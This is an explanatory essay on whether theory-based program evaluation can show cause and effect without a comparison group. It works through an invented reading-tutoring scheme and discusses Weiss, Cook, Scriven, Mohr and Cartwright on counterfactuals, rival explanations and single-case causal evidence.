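# Can theory-based evaluation show cause and effect without a comparison group?

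## What theory-based evaluation claims to show

Theory-based evaluation is a way of judging a program by stating how its activities should lead to its intended effects, then checking each step and assumption against evidence. Together, these steps and assumptions are the program theory, which many funders call a theory of change. Evaluators use this approach for social programs, public policy, foreign aid and research funding, often because they cannot form a comparison group of similar people the program did not reach. Since the 1990s, they have argued over whether, without such a group, checking a program theory can show that the program caused a result. The answer matters most where nobody can run an experiment, such as the renewal of a single neighborhood, a change in the law, or a handful of grants for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

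### A tutoring scheme, link by link

Suppose a charity pays for reading tutors in a town's primary schools. Forty pupils aged nine join in September, and the charity hopes they will score higher on the town's reading test in June. If an evaluator asks the staff why tutoring should raise scores, they might describe a chain of five links.

| Link in the program theory | What the evaluator checks | Sign that the link has broken |
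|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors hold two sessions a week | Timetables, unannounced visits | Canceled sessions |
| Pupils come to the sessions | Attendance registers | Half the group gone by November |
| Pupils practice with correction and read more fluently | Words read correctly per minute, every six weeks | Flat fluency despite good attendance |
| More fluent pupils read more on their own | Library loans, reading diaries | Books that come back unread |
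| Pupils who read more score higher in June | Test results | More reading but no better scores |

Fluency and reading at home are intermediate outcomes, or steps between the activity and the final effect. Measuring such steps can alert the charity to problems early. If attendance collapses in November, the charity can find out that month rather than learning in June that the scheme has failed.

The first two links concern delivery. The other three concern how pupils respond to the tutoring, and are harder to get right because tutoring could work in several ways. Practice might build fluency, or a child might start reading at home mainly because an adult took an interest. An evaluator who checks only the timetables and registers learns that the tutoring took place, but very little about why it should help.

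### Why improvement alone can mislead

Suppose that all five links hold. Tutors turn up, pupils attend, fluency and home reading rise, and the average score climbs from 50 out of 100 in September to 62 in June. The charity announces a gain of 12 points.

But nine-year-olds get better at reading in any school year. The charity needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same forty pupils without the program. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators usually estimate it from the outcomes of a comparison group of people outside the program. If other pupils in the same schools also started at 50 and reached 59 without a tutor, the estimated effect of the tutoring would be 3 points, a quarter of the announced gain.

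Even 3 points may be too many to credit to the tutors. Families chose to sign up, and parents who do so probably also read with their child at home. Because the example is invented, we can set the true counterfactual at 61, which is what these forty pupils would have reached without tutors. Of the 12 points, 9 came from an ordinary year of school, 2 from the kind of family that signs up, and 1 from the tutors. The 2-point error in the comparison is selection bias, which arises because those who join a program already differ from those who do not. Selection bias can also make a useful program look worthless, for example if teachers send it the pupils who are falling behind fastest.

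A randomized experiment deals with this by assigning people to the program by chance. If eighty families apply for forty places and the charity draws lots, keen parents will be split roughly equally between the two groups, and the losers' average score in June estimates what the winners would have scored without the program. But if individual scores typically spread about 10 points around the average, luck alone will often make the averages of two groups of forty differ by 2 points or more, so a lottery this small could not distinguish a 1-point effect from no effect.

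When random assignment isn't possible, a quasi-experiment builds the comparison by design or by statistics. The charity might match each tutored pupil with a child at another school who had the same score in September. Or it might give a tutor to every pupil who scored under 45 and compare those just below the cutoff with those just above it. In the 2002 paper *Randomized Experiments in Education*, Cook says such designs approximate the counterfactual that random assignment would have supplied. How close they come depends on whether the two groups' scores would have changed in the same way without tutoring.

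In the example, the program theory passed every check, but fluency and home reading also rise during an ordinary school year, so each intermediate outcome has its own counterfactual. The children may have improved because they got a year older and went to school. This is a rival explanation, an account of the observed outcome in which the program was not the cause. Finding the expected change at each step on the chart does not by itself rule it out.

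### From a textbook diagram to a condition of funding

Theory-based evaluation is older than the debate about it. In 1967 Edward Suchman's *Evaluative Research* distinguished two ways a program can fail: the staff never carry out the planned activities, or they do and the activities don't produce the intended effect. In 1972 Carol Weiss, who later became a professor of education at Harvard, proposed in her textbook *Evaluation Research* that evaluators use a program's own assumptions as their framework. Her example was a diagram of a program in which teachers visit pupils' homes. Along one route, the teacher comes to understand the family's culture and teaches in terms familiar to the child. Along another, the parents learn what the school expects and support homework and attendance. Along a third, the visit reveals a health or emotional problem and the child gets help. All the routes end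 in better reading, and Weiss urged evaluators to collect data along them. *Theory-Based Evaluation* (Rogers, 2007), a journal commentary, accompanies a reprint of the 1997 article in which Weiss retold this history.

Weiss recalled in The Evaluation Exchange in 2004 that nothing much seemed to happen for a while. Then American foundations, including the Annie E. Casey Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Ford Foundation, began to fund "comprehensive community initiatives", which worked on schools, health care, social services and the local economy in one poor neighborhood at the same time. Standard evaluation methods did not fit these programs, because the plans changed as residents took part and evaluators could not feasibly assign whole communities at random. In 1995 the Aspen Institute, a policy organization, published a volume on how to evaluate them, edited by James Connell,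 Anne Kubisch, Lisbeth Schorr and Weiss. In her chapter, *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Weiss offered theory-based evaluation "in lieu of standard evaluation methods".

A program theory can be very detailed. In the chapter, Weiss broke a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people into fifteen small steps. Young people have to hear about the course, sign up and keep attending; the trainers have to teach well; and the trainees have to absorb the lessons and then look for work. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist nearby, employers have to hire the trainees and treat them supportively, and the trainees have to stay. Any step can fail, and Weiss thought the number of steps helped to explain why such schemes achieve so little.

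Funders adopted the approach quickly, and some were already using it. Rogers notes that Australian state and federal governments made program theory routine in the 1980s and 1990s, and that many aid agencies required a "log frame", a standard table that sets out a project's logic. By 2007 many funders wanted a diagram of the project's logic in every proposal. The European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation* is a guide for evaluators of its regional spending. The 2026 edition of the *Magenta Book*, the UK Government's official handbook on evaluation, includes the approach alongside experiments and quasi-experiments.

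The versions of theory-based evaluation that spread often lacked detail. Rogers found that many organizations were content with five boxes in a row (inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes, impacts) joined by unlabeled arrows, which don't explain how each step should lead to the next. Evaluators also disagreed about what "theory" meant. Weiss observed in 2004 that some used the word for a piece of social science, some for a logical sequence of steps, and some for little more than a plan of activities. She used it for the sequence of steps, including participants' responses.

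### A weak claim and a strong one

People who recommend program theory may be claiming either of two things, and the difference is easy to lose.

The weak claim is that program theory improves an evaluation that also has a comparison group. Suppose the winners and losers of the tutoring lottery end up with similar test scores. From the scores alone, the charity cannot tell whether the tutors failed to turn up or taught something that made no difference, and the two problems need different remedies. Attendance and fluency records would help the charity tell which happened. Because of the lottery, comparing winners' fluency with losers' also gives an unbiased estimate of tutoring's effect on fluency. An estimate of fluency's effect on test scores could still be biased, because nobody assigned fluency by lot. Cook, one of the field's firmest defenders of experiments, calls the usefulness of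 this kind of analysis "beyond dispute". The UK Government likewise advises evaluators to combine the approaches, because an estimate of net impact does not explain how the change came about.

The strong claim is that a match between theory and data can replace the comparison group. *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (Connell and Kubisch, 1998), a chapter in Aspen's second volume, states it most plainly. Everyone with a stake in the program agrees beforehand which activities, in which conditions, should lead to which outcomes. If all of these then occur more or less as expected, "the outcomes will be attributable to the intervention". Weiss made a similar claim more cautiously. In 1995 she wrote that tracking the small steps makes it more plausible that the program produced the results, but she warned in the same chapter that the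 initiative might not be the cause of changes in a neighborhood's statistics. By 1997 she thought that when the steps are tracked, "causal attribution for all practical purposes seems to be within reach", though she added that such a study cannot rule out every threat to its conclusion. In 2004 her wording was "a reasonable approximation of causal explanation".

According to Connell and Kubisch, an audience should accept that an initiative worked if four conditions hold: a plausible and well-specified theory described the steps in advance; the staff carried out the activities at the expected level; the early, intermediate and long-term outcomes changed by at least the predicted amounts; and no obvious, pervasive shift in the surroundings could explain the whole sequence. They conceded that this is weaker evidence than random assignment gives, and that the most skeptical researchers would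 probably not accept it.

The tutoring scheme illustrates the skeptics' objection. If the charity had written down its five links in September and predicted a gain of 10 points, it would have passed all four parts of the test even though the program added only 1 point. The fourth part does not prevent this, because ordinary teaching happens every year and so is not a change in the surroundings. A careful evaluator could reasonably reply that the charity should have looked up how much nine-year-olds usually gain and predicted a larger gain, but that would use earlier pupils as a comparison group.

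Connell and Kubisch argued that the smaller the expected change, the more solid the counterfactual has to be, so a less solid one could suffice for community initiatives that aimed to transform whole neighborhoods. The argument has some merit, because a counterfactual does not always require a comparison group. The UK Government gives the example of a village that receives a water supply. If households then spend less time fetching water, evaluators can attribute the change to the supply without studying a second village, provided that nothing else would have changed. But the programs that evaluators usually study rarely have such large effects. Weiss herself reported that job-training schemes raise employment by 5 to 10 percent at best. She also reported that a celebrated scheme in San Diego had about 6 percent more of its participants in work after two years than its control group did,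 and that this difference had partly faded by the fifth year. Evaluators could not have detected a gain of that size without the control group, however faithfully they followed the fifteen steps.

The UK Government's official guidance now includes a qualified form of the strong claim. It says of the theory-based methods it lists, "These all allow attribution of causality, but none give precise estimates of effect sizes." It asks evaluators to rule out alternative causes first, and notes that many of these methods aim to show that a program contributed to a change, not that it produced all of it. A claim of contribution is easier to defend but less informative. The tutors' share of the 12-point rise was 1 point, but it would be just as true that they contributed if their share had been 11.

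The dispute is over the strong claim. Cook accepts the weak claim in full, concluding that theory-based evaluations complement randomized experiments but cannot replace them.

### Two causal questions

Some of the disagreement comes from people asking different questions. Some ask what effect a cause has on average, such as how much tutoring raises scores among pupils like these. Others ask whether a given cause produced a given outcome, such as whether Sam's score rose from 40 to 58 because of his tutor. Cook makes a related distinction between describing the effects of a known cause and searching for the causes of a known effect, and says that experiments were designed for the former.

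Answering one question does not answer the other. An average effect of 1 point could mean that each of the forty pupils gained 1 point, or that four gained 10 and the rest gained nothing. A lottery would give the same average either way, and it can't show which kind of pupil Sam is. If his tutor's notes record that he kept misreading pairs of vowels until the tutor noticed in October, and that his fluency jumped within weeks, they provide evidence about Sam that an average cannot. They still don't prove that the tutoring caused his improvement, because his class teacher might have spotted the same problem by Christmas. Ideally, an evaluator would know the probability of causation, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the program, given that both occurred.

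Defenders of the strong claim are usually dealing with the second question. A neighborhood initiative happens once, in one place. A foundation that has made six research grants has a small-n evaluation, one with too few units for a statistical comparison between groups. It wants to know how much of what those six grants produced would not have come about without the money, which funders call additionality. An average over many similar programs would be welcome, if it existed, but would not tell the foundation which of the six grants made a difference. A causal claim about a single case still involves a counterfactual. "Due to the grant" means that the result would not have happened without the grant, and the evaluator needs evidence for that.

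## The experimentalists' case against it

Cook's 2002 paper is mostly about why researchers so seldom run randomized experiments in schools. He thought one reason was that some foundations and scholars believed they had found an easier alternative. He spent about four pages arguing against that belief, which he had first challenged in 2000.

### What Cook says advocates assume

According to Cook, people who offer theory-based evaluation as a substitute for random assignment assume they need data only on the group that received the program. He says they treat a close match between prediction and data as validation of the program theory, even if they haven't ruled out other explanations. They also don't insist on measuring the final outcome. If the early links in the theory hold, they can argue for keeping the program because it may prove effective later.

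On these assumptions, the tutoring charity could study only its forty pupils, find good attendance and rising fluency in December, and ask for another year's funding before anyone had taken the June test. The third assumption reflects a reasonable concern, since a scheme that needs two years to raise scores would look useless if judged on scores after one.

Cook's summary is harsher than some advocates' descriptions of the approach. Connell and Kubisch wanted the long-term outcomes to change as well as the early ones, and they asked evaluators to look for an obvious shift in the surroundings. But a funder that has to decide on renewal before the long-term outcomes are known can judge only by the early links.

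### Six objections

Cook's first doubt came from writing a paper with several colleagues and James Comer on the theory behind Comer's School Development Program, a plan for reforming whole schools. The theory was not very explicit, and they could have spelled it out in several ways. The tutoring scheme has the same problem. If reading at home rises but fluency stays flat, an evaluator who wrote down the theory as "practice builds fluency" will report that it failed, while one who wrote "an adult's interest gets children reading" will report that it held.

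Cook also found the theories too linear, "a little bit too neat for our chaotic world." They rarely include feedback, or outside conditions that could strengthen or weaken a link. Five boxes in a row don't show that children who start to read well may enjoy the sessions more and so attend more often, which makes attendance partly a result of progress. They also don't show that the town library might close in January and cut reading at home, however good the tutors are.

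Few of the theories include a timeline for the expected effects. If the June scores are flat, the staff can reply that a year of extra reading takes another year to affect a test, and nobody can tell whether the effect is late or absent. Cook acknowledges that supporters of a program make similar excuses after a disappointing experiment, saying that perhaps another test or another group of pupils would have shown the benefit. He thinks those excuses eventually run out, because researchers can test each one until the only conditions left in which the program might work are too narrow to matter. Staff can keep saying that an effect needs more time for much longer if the theory doesn't include a deadline.

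Bad measurement can make a correct theory look wrong. If fluency scores stay flat, practice may not help, or the reading passage may have been so easy that most children were already near top speed in September. Better tests reduce this problem, as Cook says.

The fifth objection, a mathematical one, is that many different causal models can usually fit the same data. *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class* (Cintron and Thoemmes, 2026) gives an example with three abstract variables, which could stand for hours of tutoring, reading at home and test scores. The correlation is 0.10 between tutoring and home reading, 0.47 between home reading and scores, and 0.74 between tutoring and scores. In one model, tutoring increases home reading, which raises scores. This indirect effect is only 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, and nearly all of tutoring's effect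 on scores is direct. A second model reverses the link between home reading and scores, so that children read more at home because their scores have improved. Tutoring's indirect effect on home reading, through scores, is then 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.65. The two models describe very different processes but fit the data equally well.

Other models fit the data as well as these two. Three variables allow six equivalent models if no hidden factor affects any two of them. If each pair may be linked either by an arrow or by a hidden common cause, there are 25, or 109 counting models whose effects the data cannot pin down. Facts about how the data arose can rule some of these out. If the charity assigns tutoring by lot, then home reading, scores and hidden factors cannot have caused it, and only three of the 25 remain. If the charity also measures home reading before the test, two remain. In one, reading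 at home raises scores, and in the other, something hidden, such as parental encouragement, raises both. Cook recommends testing several models against each other instead of testing a favorite alone, but that helps only when the models predict different data, and these do not.

Cook's largest objection is the missing counterfactual. Suppose the charity solves every problem above: the staff agree on one theory that includes feedback and deadlines, the tests are excellent, and no competing model fits. If the forty pupils gain 12 points, and 11 of those would have come without tutors, the charity cannot learn this from the theory. Cook considers one substitute, "signed causes", a predicted pattern of outcomes so distinctive that only the program could have produced it, but notes that it depends on well-validated theory and very good measurement. He thinks a comparison group is safer, and a randomly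 chosen one is best.

More careful work could largely answer the first four objections, and a patient evaluator might partly answer the fifth. No amount of detail in the program theory can answer the sixth, because the theory describes pupils with tutors and does not supply the missing information about pupils without them.

### Program theory inside an experiment

Cook wanted evaluators to use program theory inside experiments, so that they could explain a trial's result as well as report it. "No more black box experiments," he wrote. He also valued detailed case studies for finding out why staff departed from the plan or what unexpected effects emerged, provided researchers collected the same data in every group.

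But even a perfect lottery supports only the part of the chain from tutoring to fluency. To learn whether fluency raises test scores, an evaluator would have to compare pupils who became fluent with pupils who did not, and the lottery doesn't make those two groups alike.

Suppose twenty of the forty winners have a lot of support at home and score 67 in June, while the other twenty have little and score 57. Suppose also that fluency makes no difference to anyone's score, but that fifteen of the well-supported pupils become fluent and only five of the others do. The twenty fluent pupils will average 64.5 and the rest 59.5. The evaluator will attribute the 5-point gap to fluency, although home support caused all of it. This is selection bias, and it can occur even when the experiment is run properly. Cook still thought the second comparison worth making, as long as evaluators label it as more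 tentative than the first.

Researchers often skip the second step and treat an effect on the intermediate outcome as evidence for the whole route. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, reviewed 487 empirical articles from three leading political science journals. Of the 161 that tested a causal mechanism quantitatively, about 40 percent did this. In one such experiment, in Chile, researchers randomly assigned some students to an hour-long tour of a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship. The visitors reported stronger emotions and more support for democratic institutions, and the researchers concluded that emotion was an important pathway from the visit to that support.

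Blackwell and colleagues prove that random assignment alone cannot justify that conclusion. Tests of this kind can "neither establish nor rule out" a mechanism, partly because averages hide differences between people. Suppose tutoring gets twenty of forty pupils to read more at home, but extra reading would raise scores only for the other twenty, whose habits don't change. On average, tutoring increases home reading and home reading raises scores, yet no pupil's score rises because tutoring made them read more. Finding no average effect on home reading would not rule out the mechanism either, since tutoring might lead some children to read more and others, who feel they have done enough, to read less. The researcher can rule it out only by assuming that tutoring never makes anyone read less.

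Researchers can learn something about the second step without randomly assigning the intermediate outcome. In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2026) reanalyze an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimated how many other men accepted women working outside the home. Researchers gave a randomly chosen group of men the true figures, then offered every man in the experiment a choice between signing his wife up for a job-search service and taking a gift card. The informed men chose the service more often, and their wives applied for more jobs over the next five months.

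The obvious program theory is that information led to sign-ups and sign-ups led to applications. If that were the only route, the information could not have affected applications from women whose husbands would have made the same choice about signing up with or without it. Assuming that the information never discouraged a man from signing up, Kwon and Roth reject the hypothesis that this was the only route. They estimate that, among women whose husbands would have refused the service either way, the information led at least 11 percent to apply for jobs. Both links in the theory held, but the theory was incomplete. Kwon and Roth could show this only because the experiment included men who had not received the information.

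A further experiment on the intermediate outcome can help with this problem, though *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), a paper for psychologists, warns that some threats to conclusions about mechanisms remain even in experiments.

These are strong reasons not to use early links in place of final outcomes. With a lottery, the charity could show that its tutors had improved fluency and still not know whether that would raise anyone's score. An evaluator with only the forty tutored pupils is worse off, because the estimate of tutoring's effect on fluency may also be biased.

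### When the trial tells little

Defenders of theory-based evaluation can answer that experiments often fail to deliver what their supporters promise, and in education there is good evidence for this. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) collected 141 randomized trials, involving more than 1.2 million pupils, from two large funders, the Education Endowment Foundation in England and the National Center for Education Evaluation in the United States. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. On the charity's test, which has a standard deviation of about 10 points, that would be 0.6 of a point.

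The typical trial could not measure an effect that small. Its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.30 standard deviations wide on average, or 3 points on the same test. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis called a trial uninformative if its results were consistent with the program being either effective or ineffective. They classified 40 percent of the trials as uninformative, 38 percent as evidence that the program had no effect, and 23 percent as evidence that it had an effect.

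Camilla Nevill, the English funder's head of evaluation, thought the label unfair. In *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, she points out that the trials also collect information on costs, delivery and other outcomes, and that a popular program's failure to beat ordinary practice should make schools wary of earlier claims for it. She also explains that greater precision is hard to achieve because a trial able to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would need more than 800 schools. Her points are fair, but *Experimental education research*, by Sims, Anders and colleagues, extended the English figures to 2025 and found no appreciable gain in precision. The funder's average trial costs around £500,000.

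A funder could reasonably decide that such a trial is a poor use of its money, but it would not follow that checking a program theory can detect what the trial missed. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis cite an estimate that American pupils gain about 0.23 standard deviations in reading between fifth and sixth grade, from a year of teaching and growing up. That is nearly four times the average effect in their trials. An evaluator who follows only the pupils in a program has to separate the program's small effect from this larger gain. If trials with thousands of pupils and a comparison group often cannot distinguish a small benefit from none, removing the comparison group will not make it easier.

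Critics of education trials don't recommend removing the comparison group either. Sims and colleagues want more small experiments that test one part of a theory, and more quasi-experiments for programs that schools already use widely. Their example of waste is the Helping Handwriting Shine trial. Its theory was that children who write slowly spend their attention on forming letters, so eight weeks of motor practice would speed up their writing and free them to compose better. Two experiments found no clear effect on writing quality or speed. A cheaper experiment on speed alone could have revealed the problem with the theory's first step earlier. This is a good argument for writing the theory down and testing its early steps, but the proposed test still has a comparison group.

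Their case for quasi-experiments rests on studies that compare a quasi-experiment with a randomized experiment on the same program. In 14 English primary-school programs, the typical selection bias was 0.03 standard deviations, and in a separate set of four programs it was 0.01. These errors are small, but 0.03 is half the average effect that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found. The bias estimates also come from schools with years of reliable test records, and apply to differences between schools that take up a program and schools that don't. Sims and colleagues warn that differences between individual pupils who join and those who don't are considerably harder to control for.

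Cook (2018) himself lists 26 assumptions that a single random assignment experiment must meet to deserve "gold standard" status, and argues that no single trial is likely to meet them all convincingly. The first four are that researchers chose a correct procedure for random assignment, carried it out properly, avoided an unlucky draw, and did not lose more people from one group than from the other. The other 22 concern matters such as statistical tests, accurate descriptions of the program and its outcome, and whether the result would hold elsewhere, and he notes that they also apply to studies without random assignment. Someone who replaces a trial with a theory-based evaluation therefore keeps most of the trial's problems and loses random assignment, whose four assumptions are the ones researchers know best how to check. Cook did not have space to compare experiments with particular alternatives,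 so the list by itself doesn't show how much better a trial would be.

Evaluators should also compare the methods as people use them. The Center for Global Development's *End the Evaluation Wars* (2014) argues that each camp holds the other's methods to tests it doesn't apply to its own. By its rough estimate, researchers began only about 200 randomized trials of development programs a year, against thousands of other evaluations, many of which ignored basic concerns about bias. A disappointing trial looks worse when compared with an ideal theory-based evaluation than with the kind Rogers found in practice, which relied on a diagram of five boxes and unlabeled arrows.

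### What an experiment borrows from theory

A more philosophical reply is that experiments depend on theory too. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue this in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, using an invented study of jury service. A court in Riverside County, California, sends reminder postcards to people it has summoned. A randomly chosen half get a version that mentions fines and imprisonment, and 10 percent more of them turn up. The researchers announce that "enforcement messages cause juror turnout", but when they repeat the experiment in Orange County, which is richer and next door, they find no effect.

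The Riverside experiment showed that some feature of one postcard changed the court's records in that county at that time. The announcement claims more than this. It attributes the effect to the threat, although the threatening card was also longer and may have had a different tone. It describes the outcome as turnout, although a clerk might have recorded excused absences as attendance. It also leaves out the conditions for the effect, which may include residents not being too affluent to worry about a fine. Random assignment cannot settle these questions, because everything on the card arrived together and everyone in the study lived in Riverside. The researchers have to rely on theory and on knowledge of courts and jurors.

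This is a serious objection to treating a trial as complete in itself. A charity that reads about a successful tutoring trial in another town needs to know what made the tutoring work and whether its own schools have the same conditions. Program theory can help with both. If the other town's tutors worked from phonics books and the charity's tutors chat about football, the trial gives the charity little reason to expect the same result. Visiting a few sessions would reveal the difference.

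However, this does not support the strong claim. Esterling and colleagues compare a causal generalization to a stool with three legs: a real causal relationship in the study, correct names for the cause and the outcome, and a correct account of the conditions. They deny that the first takes priority over the others, but insist that all three are necessary. An evaluator with a good program theory and no counterfactual still lacks the first. The other two are not secure either, since an evaluator who credits "tutoring" may be crediting the wrong part of it, as the court's researchers may have done with the threat.

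Cook comes closest to conceding part of the strong claim when he discusses case studies. He observes that journalists, historians and ethnographers persuade people about causes without experiments by working out what else would be true if their explanation were right, then looking for it. He accepts that hard thought and this kind of evidence can reduce uncertainty about a cause, "sometimes even all the uncertainty", although it is usually very difficult to know when that has happened. This concession is more useful than disappointing trials to a foundation that has six research grants and no comparison group to add.

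## Ruling out rival explanations instead of comparing groups

Engineers who investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 concluded that a failed seal in the right booster rocket caused the disaster, although they had no otherwise identical shuttle with a sound seal to compare it with. NASA trusted this conclusion enough to redesign the boosters and launch another crew. Juries, pathologists and mechanics also reach firm conclusions about single events without a comparison group. If evaluators can reason in the same way, the strong claim that theory-based evaluation can show cause and effect has a better foundation than a match between a program theory and some data.

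### Crossing causes off a list

In *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology*, Scriven (2008) turned this reasoning into a procedure for evaluators called the General Elimination Methodology. (RCT stands for randomized controlled trial.) He assumes that every event above the quantum scale has a cause. The evaluator first lists everything that can cause this kind of outcome, much as a mechanic knows the usual causes of brake failure. Each possible cause has a "modus operandi", a set of events or conditions that must be present if that cause was at work. The evaluator writes these down, examines the facts of the case and crosses off every cause whose modus operandi is not completely present. The evaluator then concludes that the remaining cause, or several remaining causes together, produced the outcome.

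Scriven gives an example from his own work on aid to extremely poor farmers in East Africa. The evaluators first established that the farmers' welfare had improved substantially after the aid arrived, and had stayed higher for a few years. They then checked for more than a dozen other possible causes, such as help from the government or another charity, money sent home by relatives who had found well-paid work elsewhere, higher prices for milk and calves, or several years of good weather. He says this takes a lot of systematic effort but no sophisticated design or statistics.

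The tutoring charity could try the same method. Its list of possible causes would include the tutors, an ordinary year of school, and parents who read with their children. All three would have left traces, so the method would keep all three as joint causes. That would be correct, since in the invented figures the tutors contributed 1 of the 12 points, school 9 and parents 2, but it would be little help to the charity in deciding whether to pay the tutors for another year.

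Scriven argues that experiments also work by elimination, and less well than their supporters think. In a school trial, everyone knows which children have tutors, so those children may try harder because of the attention, and random assignment does not rule this out. He is right about that, but random assignment does deal with many rival explanations that nobody has thought of. *Impact Evaluation With Small Cohorts* (2022), TASO's guide for English universities, explains that researchers who randomize don't need to know the other causes in advance, because chance spreads them across both groups. An evaluator who works from a list is protected only against the causes on it. Scriven acknowledges that the list may be incomplete when the effect is new, and advises evaluators to work with the list they have and extend it when necessary.

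Salazar, Mills and Verissimo (2019) used the method to examine whether a social marketing campaign had helped to increase the number of Loras, an endangered parrot on the Caribbean island of Bonaire. TASO's *General Elimination Methodology Case Study* describes what they did. They drew up a list of 29 factors from earlier reports that might have affected the population. They then interviewed 33 people, including vets, biologists, officials, tourism workers and local residents, and asked them to sort cards showing the factors by whether each had made a difference. A factor stayed on the list if at least two-thirds of the interviewees thought it had. Eighteen stayed, of which 12 were thought to have helped the parrots. The researchers then looked for documentary evidence on those 12. They found support for nine and crossed off the other three, one because the evidence contradicted it and two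 because they found no evidence either way. The remaining nine concerned changes in the law, the campaign, and lessons in schools, and the researchers concluded that the campaign had influenced the population.

The campaign may well have helped, but this finding is weaker than what the method promises. The card sort recorded what people believed about causes, not whether a cause's trace was missing. The two factors with no documents may have been real causes that nobody wrote about. With nine causes not ruled out, a conservation group learns that the campaign probably helped, alongside an amnesty for pet parrots and school lessons, but not whether the amnesty and lessons would have been enough without the campaign.

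TASO also made up an example closer to the tutoring scheme, in which a university runs an enrichment program for disadvantaged sixth-formers and wants to know whether it raises their grades. Late in the evaluation, teachers point out that the selection process favored students who were already likely to get high grades. The fictional evaluators record this as a rival explanation but still conclude that the program raised grades, and they describe choosing students with academic potential as one of its core components. Nothing in the procedure itself prevents evaluators from listing selection bias as a rival explanation and then crediting it to the program.

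### Signed causes

Mohr (1999), in *The Qualitative Method of Impact Analysis*, thinks elimination is rarely enough by itself, because evaluators can rarely identify or control every other cause. He puts more weight on evidence that the program's "signature" was present, an idea he takes from a 1976 paper by Scriven. A signature can include the chain of events through which the cause leads to the outcome and side effects that appear when the cause is active. For example, a mechanic who suspects a stuck thermostat feels which hoses are hot. Cook's "signed causes", which have distinctive patterns of outcomes, are the same idea.

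Suppose the reading tutors teach 40 uncommon words that no class teacher covers. The evaluator tests the children on these and on 40 equally uncommon words that nobody teaches. In September the children can read 5 words from each set. In June they can read 30 of the taught words and 8 of the others. A year of school or a home full of books would probably have raised both scores by about the same amount, so the tutors almost certainly taught the children most of the 25 extra words they can read from the taught set. The charity has shown this without testing any untutored children, although it did have to compare two sets of words.

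The example shows why Cook thought that signed causes depend on precise theory and valid measures. If tutoring makes children better at working out unfamiliar words, they will improve on both sets, and the pattern will fade even though the tutoring is working very well. If the untaught words are harder, some of the gap will appear even if the tutoring has no effect. The larger difficulty is that the signature applies only to the forty words. The June reading test may contain none of them, and a 12-point rise on that test is not enough to show what caused it.

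Many social programs also aim to prevent something from happening. Mohr discusses a former prisoner who finds steady work and commits no more crimes. A heart attack damages tissue that a pathologist can examine, but there is no comparable physical connection between a job and a burglary that never took place. For human behavior, Mohr proposes looking for people's "operative reasons", which he regards as the physical causes of what they do. To discover those reasons, the evaluator usually has to ask people.

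### When the counterfactual seems to give the wrong answer

Some defenders of single-case reasoning go further and deny that a cause has to make a counterfactual difference. Mohr imagines a woman who dies of a heart attack but would have died at that moment anyway from something else. The counterfactual test implies that the heart attack did not kill her, but the pathologist who examines the tissue correctly reports that it did. In Scriven's baseball example, an outfielder makes an easy catch while a teammate stands behind him, ready to take the ball if he misses, and the outfielder is still the one who caught it.

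These examples are good evidence about what people mean by "cause", but they are less help in deciding what to fund. Suppose a foundation pays for a study that another funder was about to pay for. The bank records and acknowledgments show that the foundation's money produced the study, and that claim is true in the same sense as the claim about the catch. But the grant's additionality is zero, because the study would have existed without it. A coach deciding whether he needs both outfielders has to consider the one who didn't catch the ball, and a funder likewise has to consider what would have happened without its grant.

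### Cartwright's evidence for a single case

The philosopher Cartwright (2022) argues in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case* that evaluators can support a causal claim about one case without finding a second case to match it. She calls a trial's evidence "anonymous" because even a perfect trial does not identify which participants the treatment helped, whereas a case study can provide "individualized" evidence.

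She represents what can happen to one individual with an equation:

outcome = α × T + W

The outcome for Sam, the pupil whose score rose from 40 to 58, is his June score. T is 1 if he has a tutor and 0 if he does not. W is the combined effect of everything that influences his score independently of the tutoring. α is the number of points that tutoring adds for Sam. It depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the conditions a cause needs to work, as a match needs oxygen to light. A trial estimates the average α across all its pupils, whereas in a case study of Sam the evaluator looks for evidence that his own α is above zero.

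That evidence can come indirectly, from ruling out other causes, or directly, from examining the link between this cause and this effect. Cartwright lists four kinds of direct evidence and illustrates them with someone who swallows a poison by mistake, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives. The table adds what an evaluator might find about Sam.

| Kind of evidence | The poison and the emetic | Sam and his tutor |
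|---|---|---|
| Other causes ruled out | Few people survive this poison, and the patient had no antidote or built-up tolerance | No new glasses, no change of class teacher, no extra help at home |
| Support factors present | The patient took the emetic before the stomach absorbed much poison | Sam came to nearly every session |
| Expected intermediate step | The patient vomited | Sam stopped misreading pairs of vowels |
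| Side effects of the cause at work | The vomit contained a lot of poison | Sam mutters the tutor's rhyme about vowels when he is stuck |
| Timing and size of the effect | Symptoms matched the amount of poison left in the body | Sam's fluency jumped within weeks of the tutor's lesson on vowels |

The entries in the last column would persuade most people that the tutor helped Sam. I expect the rhyme alone would convince his parents. They would have much more trouble saying how much the tutor helped. Sam's 58 points equal α plus W, and the evidence in the table is consistent with the tutor having added either 15 points or two. Setting T to zero leaves W, so W is Sam's counterfactual score, the one he would have gotten without the tutor, and the evaluator still has to estimate it.

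In the poisoning case, the evaluator has a very good estimate of W. Few people survive the poison, so W is close to certain death. The evaluator knows this from earlier patients who swallowed the poison and did not take an emetic. Those patients serve as the comparison group, so no one had to set one up for this patient. Evaluators of social programs seldom have such definite evidence from earlier cases.

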